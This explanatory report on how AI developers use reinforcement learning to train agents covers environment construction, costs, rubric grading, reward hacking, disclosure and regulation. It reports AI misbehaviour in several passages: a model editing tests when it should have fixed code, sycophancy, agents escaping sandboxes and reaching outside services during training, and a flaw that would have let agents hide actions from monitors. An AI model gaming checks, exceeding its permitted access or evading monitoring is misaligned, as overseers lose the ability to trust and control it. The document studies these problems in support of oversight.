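Because so few pull requests qualify, developers also deliberately insert faults into working programs. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team turned recent pull requests into tasks, and also inserted faults into existing code and generated a matching fault report for each. Inserted faults are plentiful, but they may be less like programmers' real mistakes. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes reusing environments that already work, for example by rewriting their tasks or making them harder.

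DeepSeek is unusually specific about its numbers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 agent tasks:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | real search tools | synthesized |
| Faults in code repositories | 24,667 | real code and tools | extracted from existing sources |
| Mathematics, logic and data science with a code interpreter | 5,908 | real | extracted from existing sources |
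| General tasks | 4,417 | 1,827 synthesized environments | synthesized |

For the search tasks, one language-model agent explored obscure subjects on the web and wrote questions with answers. Other agents tried to answer the questions, and another checked every answer by searching. DeepSeek kept a question only if the first agent's answer was right and all the other answers were wrong, so these tasks were hard for the models it already had.

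The general tasks required entire environments, which an agent built in four steps.

1. For a category such as trip planning, the agent collected data from the internet and stored it in a database.
2. It wrote tools for using the data, such as one that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It wrote an easy task and two programs, one to solve the task with the tools and one to check a solution. It revised the programs until the solution passed the check.
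4. It made the task harder in stages, changing the programs and adding tools where necessary.

One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, both restaurants must have at least four stars and together cost less than 350 yuan. Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. If a hypothetical city had 30 hotels, 50 restaurants and 40 attractions, there would be 2.94 million ways to choose a hotel, two restaurants and an attraction for one day. The checker only has to look up the chosen places and compare a few numbers.

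In this method, the same agent writes the task, the solution and the checker. The same mistake can therefore appear in all three, and the wrong solution will still pass.

DeepSeek trained on the results with RL and kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. It also had to get the model to start using tools while reasoning, which it did with prompts that asked for both. The model followed these prompts unreliably, but it occasionally produced good attempts that RL could reinforce.

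Newer work automates environment building further. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that a language model can build a tool-using environment in about three minutes, using about 220,000 tokens, with a success rate of 92.9%. At that speed, the number of environments is no longer much of a constraint for simple tools. The success rate for construction doesn't show whether the environments resemble real work closely enough to be worth training on.

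### How much of the improvement came from RL

These reports show clearly that developers train agents with RL on a large scale, but it is less clear from them how much RL contributed. V3.2's scores, for instance, combine the effects of RL, imitation of RL-trained specialists and a better starting model. *QUEST* (2026) reports that an open 35-billion-parameter research agent approaches or beats closed ones on eight benchmarks, but RL was the last of three kinds of training the agent received.

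ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article from the second half of 2026 about the trade in training data, compares Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, with MiMo-V2.6, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Most of Mistral Large 4's gain on several benchmarks came from RL, while SFT seems to have contributed more in MiMo-V2.6. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers may get more from SFT because they do more distillation. Another possible reason is that SFT comes first, so a model that has already learned a skill by imitation has less left to gain from RL. Similarly, R1's last RL stage added under two points on AIME.

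Kourabi and Patel believe that purchased environments played a large part in the improvement of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They also say that better work in PowerPoint or Excel follows directly from more RL. This is plausible for skills a base model would hardly learn from text, but it is their judgement rather than a measurement. Measuring the effect would take two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained in the environments.

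### What environments cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees gave broadly consistent prices, and Kourabi and Patel give the same figure for simple websites:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely up to $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive sale to one developer | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
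| Typical contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |

The copies are less expensive than they look because many tasks can share one. A $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each. A $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to each, which is within the range of a task's own cost.

The compute used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize, a company that sells coding environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task they train on, so a cheap but faulty task may waste more money than it saves. The estimate supports Mechanize's case for buying good tasks, and it cannot apply to every developer. On one reading of DeepSeek's figures, V3.2's RL took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, and that minimum would cost about $530,000 at $2 an hour. Even if all of that compute had gone to the 85,000 agent tasks, it would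 come to roughly $6 per task. DeepSeek may have spent several times the minimum, but it is very unlikely to have spent the 400 times needed to match Mechanize's estimate. The largest developers may come closer, since they presumably train bigger models on longer tasks, with many more attempts at each.

Buyers wanted tasks the model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. At a success rate of 2%, every attempt fails in 85% of groups of eight but only 27% of groups of 64. One interviewee suggested including some tasks the model can't solve yet, because it may become able to solve them later in the run. A developer might discard a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts, so developers have to keep buying or making harder tasks as models improve.

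Total spending is much less certain than the price of a task. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the venture capital firm Wing, estimates Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The two figures are compatible, since the first is a plan under discussion and the second an estimate of existing contracts. Even $1 billion would be small beside a large developer's compute budget. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026.

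Suppliers have grown quickly. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. Larger data companies have since moved in. Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade tasks, bought the environment builder Deeptune in July. According to Riley's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026), Deeptune's team had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from AI model developers, and roughly two-thirds went to the contractors who did the work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), attributes these figures to a financial document that The Information obtained. In November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor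 Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

Annualized revenue at Snorkel AI, another data company, grew from about $20 million to more than $350 million within a year, according to *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (Reuters, September 2026). ChinaTalk estimates American companies' data sales to Chinese developers at roughly half a billion dollars. All these sums include datasets and expert grading as well as environments, so adding them up would greatly overstate what developers spend on environments. They are better evidence that human experts are still part of the process. Snorkel's chief executive expects all useful training data to involve some human work for the foreseeable future, and all of it to need automation too.

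Some developers build their own environments, partly to avoid paying suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret. Google has an advantage in office work because it owns Docs, Sheets and Slides and knows how people use them. But in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel thought Google was using a smaller share of its compute for post-training than its rivals were.

### Grading work that has no single right answer

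A test can check whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, but not whether a presentation is persuasive. To grade work like the presentation, developers often use a rubric, a list of written criteria with points for each, and have a language model decide how many points an answer earns. In an example from ChinaTalk, a developer wants better slides, so a supplier might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire management consultants and designers to write the rubric. For HealthBench, a test of AI models on health questions, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write criteria.

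With a rubric, a model can learn even when every attempt is poor. Under right-or-wrong grading, eight failed attempts at a coding task all score 0, and the model learns nothing from them. Eight poor presentations graded with a rubric will probably earn different scores, so the model can learn from the least bad of them. But partial credit can also reinforce serious mistakes. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for correct figures and 6 for structure and design. A well-structured, well-designed presentation with wrong figures gets 6 out of 10. If the other attempts average 5, this one scores above average, and training makes everything in it more likely, including the wrong figures.

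The language model that applies the rubric adds errors of its own. Li and colleagues cite studies in which superficial features of an answer swayed such judges. They also warn that a model may learn one judge's preferences instead of getting better at the task. To check for this, a developer can have people or a different judge assess the results. In OpenAI's GDPval test, human experts compare a model's work with a professional's, using real work products from 44 occupations. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel reported that the best model, GPT-5.2, won or tied about 71% of these comparisons. That is good evidence of progress on office tasks, though GDPval doesn't measure how much of it came from RL.

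DeepSeek seems to have become more confident in learned grading. It used R1's reward models only briefly because it feared reward hacking. For V3.2, it combined reasoning, agent and general tasks in a single RL stage lasting thousands of steps, with a language model and rubrics grading the general tasks. Perhaps rubrics are harder to exploit than R1's reward models were. The checkable tasks in the same mixture may also have limited how far the model could drift towards answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek's description doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

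*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reports that OpenAI used a language model with a rubric to train o1 and later models on when to refuse a request, and that OpenAI found the behaviour carried over well to unfamiliar cases. The article also says that GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because OpenAI had trained it with RL on data about what users liked. A rubric can exclude flattery from the score, but only if its writer anticipates the problem.

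### Does skill transfer beyond checkable tasks?

Part of the case for large spending on environments rests on the hope that training on checkable tasks will improve models at all kinds of work, which would make rubrics much less important. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, describes the developers' bet that a model that has practised millions of tasks in thousands of environments will learn general habits, such as recovering from errors and making progress on vague goals, and apply them anywhere. He doubts that the effect is strong enough.

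DeepSeek's scores for R1 after each stage give a rough measure of how much training on reasoning tasks helps with general requests. The RL stage on reasoning tasks raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general requests, by about 6 points. The last stage, which added reward models for such requests, raised it by about 25. The comparison may overstate the last stage's effect, because AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, and the reward models may favour the same features of an answer.

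Other evidence is also mixed. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, o3 can work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in and reasoning about details, a skill OpenAI had not explicitly trained. But Epoch AI found that reasoning training hardly improved scores on a test of that skill. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same mathematics training raised one model's scores on many other tests and lowered another model's. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others.

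The Scale AI manager told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalization but that it has "fundamental limitations". Scale AI has a commercial reason to think so, because it sells environments, and limited transfer means that developers must buy them for every kind of work. Developers' purchases also suggest that transfer is limited, since they would not need to pay $300,000 for a copy of an office program if coding tasks taught a model to file expense reports. But the purchases are weak evidence of how strong transfer is, because buying the copy would also make sense if transfer worked fairly well and direct practice worked a little better.

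Transfer from short tasks to long ones is a separate problem. Patel quotes Amodei as saying that a model may do worse on texts much longer than those it trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that RL on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was talking about length of text, but a long task also requires a model to keep to a plan and detect its own mistakes. Some of those skills could transfer from short tasks even if handling very long texts needs its own training.

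### Tasks that a model cannot repeat thousands of times

Patel also argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel, each from an identical starting point. His example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and programs much as a person does. Computer use has improved more slowly than coding, even though it's easy to check whether a model ordered the right item from a shop. A developer can run a thousand copies of a repository side by side, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

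The argument depends on how little a model learns from each attempt. A person may learn to use a new program after a few tries, whereas RL takes many attempts to identify which actions helped. Patel accepts that computer use has other difficulties too. Pretraining data contains less good material on computer use than on code, and video quickly reaches the limit of how much input a model can handle.

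Evidence from 2026 suggests that, for common software, this obstacle is mainly one of cost and quality. OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites by January, and Deeptune had rebuilt hundreds of applications by July. At these prices, a large developer can afford copies of most widely used programs. Poor quality is a bigger problem. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many of the copies are buggy websites made hastily with AI, and useless for training. A model that trains on one may learn to work around faults that the real site doesn't have. Patel himself expects rapid progress on computer use once models can write faithful copies.

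His argument may need a small correction, because DeepSeek's search tasks, the largest group in V3.2's agent training, used the live web, which changes from day to day. Training evidently doesn't always require an exact replay. Searches cost little, thousands can run at once, and one attempt doesn't change what the next one finds. Buying a plane ticket or sending an email does change something, so those tasks need a copy.

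Patel's argument is much stronger for work whose results depend on other people. His examples are building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. Nobody can restore the starting conditions after a failed attempt, and the outcome may take months or years. A model that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average for one success. It might make that many attempts at a repository in an afternoon, but trying to build 50 companies would be extremely expensive. Even then, the developer would struggle to tell which decision had caused the success, because the companies would have faced different customers and competitors.

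A developer could instead break such work into parts that can be repeated, such as drafting a contract or analysing sales, and hope that the skills combine. It could also train models on data from real use, as Cursor already does by turning data from its users into training tasks. Patel wants models to keep learning from their work after release and thinks the present practice wastes the most valuable data. Models would then gain experience that no training environment contains, but each situation would still occur only once, so they would have to learn much more from a single attempt than RL now allows.

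### Reward hacking

Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. On a mathematics problem, a model can do little to cheat except guess. An agent can also change files, search for information and run programs, so it has many more ways to satisfy the grader without doing the work. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an outside evaluator found Claude 3.7 Sonnet changing the tests in a coding task instead of fixing the program. Anthropic reduced such behaviour considerably in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring. Barber and Denain note that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but that the problem remained a top priority. One founder told them that checking a grader against hacks takes "many many iterations".

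Measured rates of reward hacking are hard to compare because they depend on the tasks and on how evaluators look for hacks. They also tend to be too low, since a hack that fools both the grader and the reviewer counts as a success.

Faulty graders harm training most on hard tasks. If a model earns rewards by hacking the grader in 1% of attempts and by solving the task honestly in 20%, about one rewarded attempt in 21 is a hack. If it solves the task honestly in only 1% of attempts, half of the rewarded attempts are hacks, and if it can't solve the task at all, all of them are. GRPO makes this worse because it gives rare successes the largest advantages.

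Choosing tasks by their pass rate doesn't remove the fault and can select for it. If a task is impossible to do honestly but can be hacked in 1% of attempts, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. It would then pass a filter like DeepSeek's and look like a usefully difficult task. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero might be impossible, unless a person had solved it without seeing the answer. The same check would be useful for tasks with a low pass rate, but it takes an expert's time for each one, which is a large part of why good tasks are expensive.

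Reward hacking therefore limits how far a developer can scale RL by adding compute alone. More training on a faulty task reinforces the hack, and the pass rate on the training tasks rises just as it would if the model were learning the work. A developer can't tell the two apart from a smooth curve of the kind Khatri and colleagues fitted, because the curve is based on the grader's scores. The developer also needs separate tests with graders the model has not trained against, and people to read some of the attempts.

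## 2024 to 2026: What developers withhold and why

Outsiders cannot check the training of the largest models for reward hacking, because the companies do not release the models' attempts, the graders or most of the training curves. Outside estimates of RL compute are rough for the same reason.

### What six developers have published

The table lists what an outsider would need to judge how much RLVR contributed to a model. The last column covers the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that developed Tülu 3. A dash means the developer is not known to have published anything specific.

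| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Muse Spark) | DeepSeek | Ai2 (Tülu 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute | relative only (o3 ten times o1) | general statements | general statements | – | GPU-hours for R1, a share of pretraining cost for V3.2 | GPU-hours |
| Reward curves | accuracy against compute, without units | – | – | accuracy against steps of unknown size | accuracy against steps for R1-Zero | reward against amount of training |
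| RL algorithm | – | – | – | – | GRPO, with settings | PPO, with settings and code |
| Tasks and environments | – | – | – | – | numbers and types | the training prompts |
| Base model without RL | not released | not released | not released | not released | released | released (Meta's Llama 3.1) |
| Reasoning text | summaries | summaries since Claude 4 | summaries | unclear | complete | complete |

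Once DeepSeek had published its settings, anyone could work out that the early estimate of R1-Zero's operations was 40 to 100 times too high. Nobody can correct the estimates for o1 in the same way. Other Chinese developers of open models publish at least the order of their training stages. Lambert lists GLM-5's stages as SFT, then RL on reasoning, then RL on agent tasks, then RL on general requests.

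The large American developers publish long documents about their models, but these mostly cover risks and behaviour. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, runs to more than 150 pages. It has sections on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and flattery, but none on training data, RL compute or the RL algorithm. On ImpossibleBench, a test of reward hacking where lower scores are better, Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 scored 0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11.8. An outsider can learn from this that Muse Spark rarely cheats on such tasks, but not whether this is due to better graders, monitoring during training or something else.

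### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 across 13 companies, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 37 of 2023. Training data and training compute are among the topics companies disclose least about. The 2025 edition, the third, was still the latest when Exame covered it in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026).

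IBM scored 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year and Meta's by 29. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

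The fall happened partly because the researchers replaced many indicators and made several others stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers questioned the company's commitment to publish it.

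The index is a poor guide to what companies disclose about RL. Nine of its indicators concern compute, including the total for the final training run, the total with experiments and the division of compute among teams, but none covers RL's share. A company could earn the point for training compute by reporting a single total, and outsiders would still not know whether RL took 1% of it or half. DeepSeek has published more about its RL than any other developer of comparable models, but it scores below average because the index also covers topics such as usage statistics and policies for users.

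The scores suggest that secrecy is partly a choice. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, compute and other resources behind their models. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency mostly reflects how much a company prioritizes it. They think that the largest American developers, which all score near the middle, want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM's example has limits, because IBM does not compete to build the most capable model and so has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI does.

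### Competition

Most of the evidence on motives comes from OpenAI. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company gave competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. In 2024 it cited competitive advantage, among other reasons, for hiding o1's reasoning. These stated motives fit what the company did. Its reasons for leaving other details out of the o1 post, such as the units on the compute axis, can only be inferred.

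In June 2026 OpenAI employees and others debated whether the o1 announcement had given away too much. The announcement disclosed few details, but its two charts showed that accuracy kept rising with RL compute. That may have been more useful than the name of an algorithm to a competitor deciding whether to spend heavily on RL. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after the announcement. The announcement cannot fully explain R1, since DeepSeek had published the RL algorithm GRPO seven months before o1 was announced.

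There is good evidence that publishing a method helps competitors. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk given at Cornell University in November (Lambert, 2026), traces DeepSeek's recipe for V4, which uses specialist models and on-policy distillation, back to Xiaomi's open model MiMo-V2-Flash. Nvidia used the same recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Lambert adds that the latest GPT models use it too, though he gives no source for this. If he is right, OpenAI has benefited from a competitor's openness without having to publish its own methods.

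How much a competitor gains from a disclosure depends on what is disclosed. Some gains come from small technical fixes, such as the 32-bit numbers that Khatri and colleagues used in one layer. A competitor can copy such a fix in an afternoon after reading about it, but can't get more compute by learning how much a developer used. Competition therefore explains the secrecy about training recipes better than the secrecy about compute totals. A total could still have some commercial value, because it would help competitors decide how to divide their own budgets and could help investors and customers judge whether a developer's next gain will be expensive.

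### Distillation

Hiding the reasoning text also protects a developer from distillation. DeepSeek used 800,000 answers to distill several models, one of which beat o1-mini on AIME. If a competitor bought that many answers from a developer that shows its full reasoning, at 5,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000, far less than training a good reasoning model from scratch.

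Summaries make distillation harder, because a model that imitates a summary does not learn the steps that led to the answer. They do not prevent it altogether, since the final answers are also useful training data.

A competitor can distill a model from its outputs without knowing its RL compute or algorithm, so the threat of distillation does not explain why a developer would hide either. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* reports that OpenAI introduced fingerprint scans, offline servers and restrictions on internet use after suspicions that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Only approved staff could discuss o1, and only in designated areas. These measures protect against theft and leaks by employees, but they don't stop a paying customer from collecting answers, so OpenAI was probably at least as worried about its methods leaking as about distillation.

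### Contracts and copyright

Developers buy environments from other companies, in a trade that Barber and Denain describe as largely hidden from public view. The high price of exclusive rights is strong evidence that developers value keeping tasks from competitors. For a task that ordinarily costs $1,000, a developer pays an extra $3,000 to $4,000 for exclusivity, and would waste that money by publishing the task. A supplier that sells the same task to several developers also has a reason to keep it private, because nobody would pay for a task that is free online.

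Even a supplier may know little about how developers use its environments in training. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use an environment for RL and how much to produce examples for SFT. Interviews with suppliers can therefore show what developers buy, but not how much it improved a model. Some software companies also work directly with developers, such as Benchling with Anthropic on biology and Shopify with OpenAI on shopping. Barber and Denain think these companies often help build environments or tasks, but the details are not public.

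Copyright is a likely motive for withholding training data, though developers have little reason to say so. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. A developer that lists its training texts helps possible plaintiffs find grounds to sue. The legal risk applies mainly to pretraining, since in RL the model writes most of the text itself, but it could still matter for RL environments that contain copies of websites or commercial software.

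### Security

Security is a good reason to withhold some things for a while. After its agents escaped from test environments in 2026, OpenAI set other agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems. They found one in Brotli, a widely used compression program. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could have used it to run their own code on systems that depend on popular web software. OpenAI told Brotli's developers, who released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. Announcing the flaw before it was fixed would have helped attackers.

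The same reasoning applies to the exact workings of a monitor that watches agents during training, since a description could end up in the training text of later models and help them evade the monitor. It hardly applies to the number of GPU-hours in an RL run. A broader security argument is that a published recipe would help less careful developers or hostile governments build dangerous models. That argument is strongest for methods that are cheap to use once known.

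### Why full disclosure would not be enough

Even if a large developer published everything, few outsiders could repeat its work. Lambert says that full post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires, much as pretraining had already done by the beginning of 2023. He thinks the problem can be solved, but only with a lot of money and commitment.

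He reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divided their compute. Between early 2024 and the end of 2026, pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%, while the share of post-training, including RL, rose from 5% to 55%. If this is right, post-training now takes about eight times as much compute as pretraining at these two companies, well past the parity that Epoch AI had forecast. But the figures for the later quarters are estimates, and the companies have published nothing to check them against. The shares are also company-wide, and the 55% includes experiments, so the ratio for any single model could be quite different. Pretraining compute may not have shrunk, because if total compute grew tenfold over the period, 7% of the new total would be slightly more than 67% of the old one.

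Agent tasks are one reason why RL has become so expensive. Lambert shows figures from Microsoft AI for about a million rollouts on one day of a production run. A turn here is one round of action and response:

| Type of problem | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
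| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If the average rollout took half an hour, completing a million in a day would require running about 21,000 at a time. A university group could run far fewer. Even a training step as small as R1-Zero's, with 512 rollouts, would need nearly 800 hours of combined running time if each rollout took 93 minutes.

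Lambert also describes memory and compute demands that small experiments don't reveal. Long rollouts use a lot of memory, and language models that grade other models' work need their own GPUs. OpenAI now also monitors its agents' reasoning. Lambert estimates that this takes about 20% of the inference compute it covers, while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same 20% as an average addition to the compute for parts of training. An outsider who estimated RL compute from the number and length of rollouts would miss the compute used for grading and monitoring.

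Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports, citing Stanford's AI Index, that most notable models released in 2025 came without their training code. This limits attempts to reproduce results. For agents, the code for the training loop is only a small part of what is missing. OpenAI has built what it calls an offline world, a large collection of stored web pages that its agents can browse during training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Anyone repeating the training would need that collection or a good substitute.

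Research on training methods is expensive too. Even at the $2 an hour typical for older chips, the 400,000 GPU-hours that Khatri and colleagues used would cost $800,000. The final RLVR run for the largest Tülu 3 model cost about $24,000 at that price. Open researchers can still do useful work on this smaller scale, and Lambert thinks the published literature leaves them many important questions to study. But they cannot test whether a result holds for the largest models.

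Developers themselves may not know exactly what caused a gain. A company would have to train a second model without RL to measure RL's effect on a finished one, and several more to separate the effects of better tasks and more compute. No company has a commercial reason to repeat its most expensive runs for this. Smaller tests can mislead. Khatri and colleagues found that the 32-bit fix made a large difference to their early recipe but hardly any to the final one. A developer that had tested it only on the early recipe could have reported, in good faith, a large gain that competitors with better recipes would not have reproduced.

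In Lambert's (2026) interview *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI describes what developers might be measuring internally. A pretraining team, for instance, may track its compute multiplier, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed for the same result. Staff would then combine such figures from several teams, partly by intuition, to predict how good the next model will be. Denain doubts that insiders currently have a particular piece of evidence that would make outsiders far more alarmed, though he stresses that he doesn't know. On this view, disclosure would considerably improve outsiders' estimates of what RL contributed, but it wouldn't give them a precise figure, because the developers probably don't have one.

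### What the law requires

Three laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties:

| Law | Threshold | Does RL count? | Who sees the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | yes | EU and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | yes, by name | no duty to publish it |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | probably, as in California | no duty to publish it |

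The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. According to its preamble, that total includes the computation for all activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL is clearly one of these activities, and generating the rollouts should count as well as updating the weights. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take the same broad approach.

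The compute used for RL can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Post-training that used 4% as much compute would put the total above it, and DeepSeek reported more than 10% for V3.2. The rule of thumb is too rough to establish whether this model exceeds the threshold, but the example shows why a regulator needs the compute figure for RL as well as for pretraining.

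Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes responsible for the result as a provider if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the second-hand report about Cursor's Composer 1.5 is accurate, its RL used well over that share.

The Act requires providers to document their training methods, their data and the computation used, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Those bodies must protect trade secrets, and the public gets only a summary of the training content. The Act may therefore help regulators learn how much RL compute a model received, but it does not make that figure public.

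California's SB 53 is clearer about RL. Its definition of a frontier model counts the compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a report with details including its intended uses and their assessment of catastrophic risks, but they don't have to publish the amount of compute that brought them under the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same threshold, and lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely.

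These laws lead to documents about risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company links to both SB 53 and the AI Act, defines dangers such as harmful manipulation and loss of control and describes how OpenAI assesses them. Such a framework can do this without explaining how the company trains its models.

New proposals might not change this. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes an October 2026 framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This is related to RL compute but not the same. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the company wants them to be based on capabilities. Under such rules, a regulator would test what a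 model can do, and a developer might never have to report its compute.

### The pause of September 2026

Until 2026, outsiders wanted information about RL mainly to forecast progress. A series of incidents at OpenAI then gave them a more urgent reason, which is that a fault in the training environment can harm people outside the company. This can happen because, during RL on agent tasks, a model uses real tools long before anyone decides to release it.

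OpenAI paused RL twice. The first pause followed the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July, when models in a security test broke out of their isolated environment. OpenAI stopped runs in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume one by one as it checked them. In August it announced that it had paused RL for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned RL run on hold.

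The second pause began in September, after a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models and resumed RL on 1 October.

Singh, writing for Reuters, dates the incident to 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. The dates could both be right, in which case OpenAI took 18 days to pause training after the incident, or one report may have the wrong day.

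The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. OpenAI then announced that it would train its most capable models without internet access. Its own tests had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside. The company says it will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that it has not said what those safeguards would be.

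OpenAI gave two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, some access to its internal systems for a pilot review. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for released products, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the repairs.

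OpenAI has also proposed that a safety case should come before each frontier RL run. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Nuclear plant operators have to provide them, for example. This would move the main check from a model's release to the start of its training, which makes sense if the danger begins there. How much this would help depends on who reads the safety case. A reviewer would need to know which tools the model can use, how the graders work and what the monitors can miss, and developers now keep most of that secret. If only the company's staff see the safety case, outsiders will be no better informed than they were in September.

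### The case against disclosure

The strongest objection to wider disclosure is that it would speed up the spread of dangerous abilities. The history of RLVR gives this some support, since many developers adopted DeepSeek's methods soon after it published them. A company that takes safety seriously may reasonably not want to help others catch up, particularly those that would train agents with fewer precautions. But a company that merely wants to stay ahead would give the same explanation, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

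Disclosure could also intensify competition. If a company learned that its main rival spends 55% of its compute on post-training, it might feel pressure to match it. Secrecy may do little to prevent this, because estimates like the one from SemiAnalysis circulate anyway, and an exaggerated estimate could intensify competition more than the true figure would.

Published figures can also mislead. R1-Zero's RL looks much larger relative to pretraining in GPU-hours than in FLOP, and a company could choose whichever measure made it look better. A figure for RL compute would be of limited use without rules on which unit to use and how to count failed runs, experiments, and specialist models whose outputs trained the final model. Writing these rules would take time, and developers would have to keep records that fit them. These difficulties support creating a common standard more than they justify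 publishing nothing until one exists.

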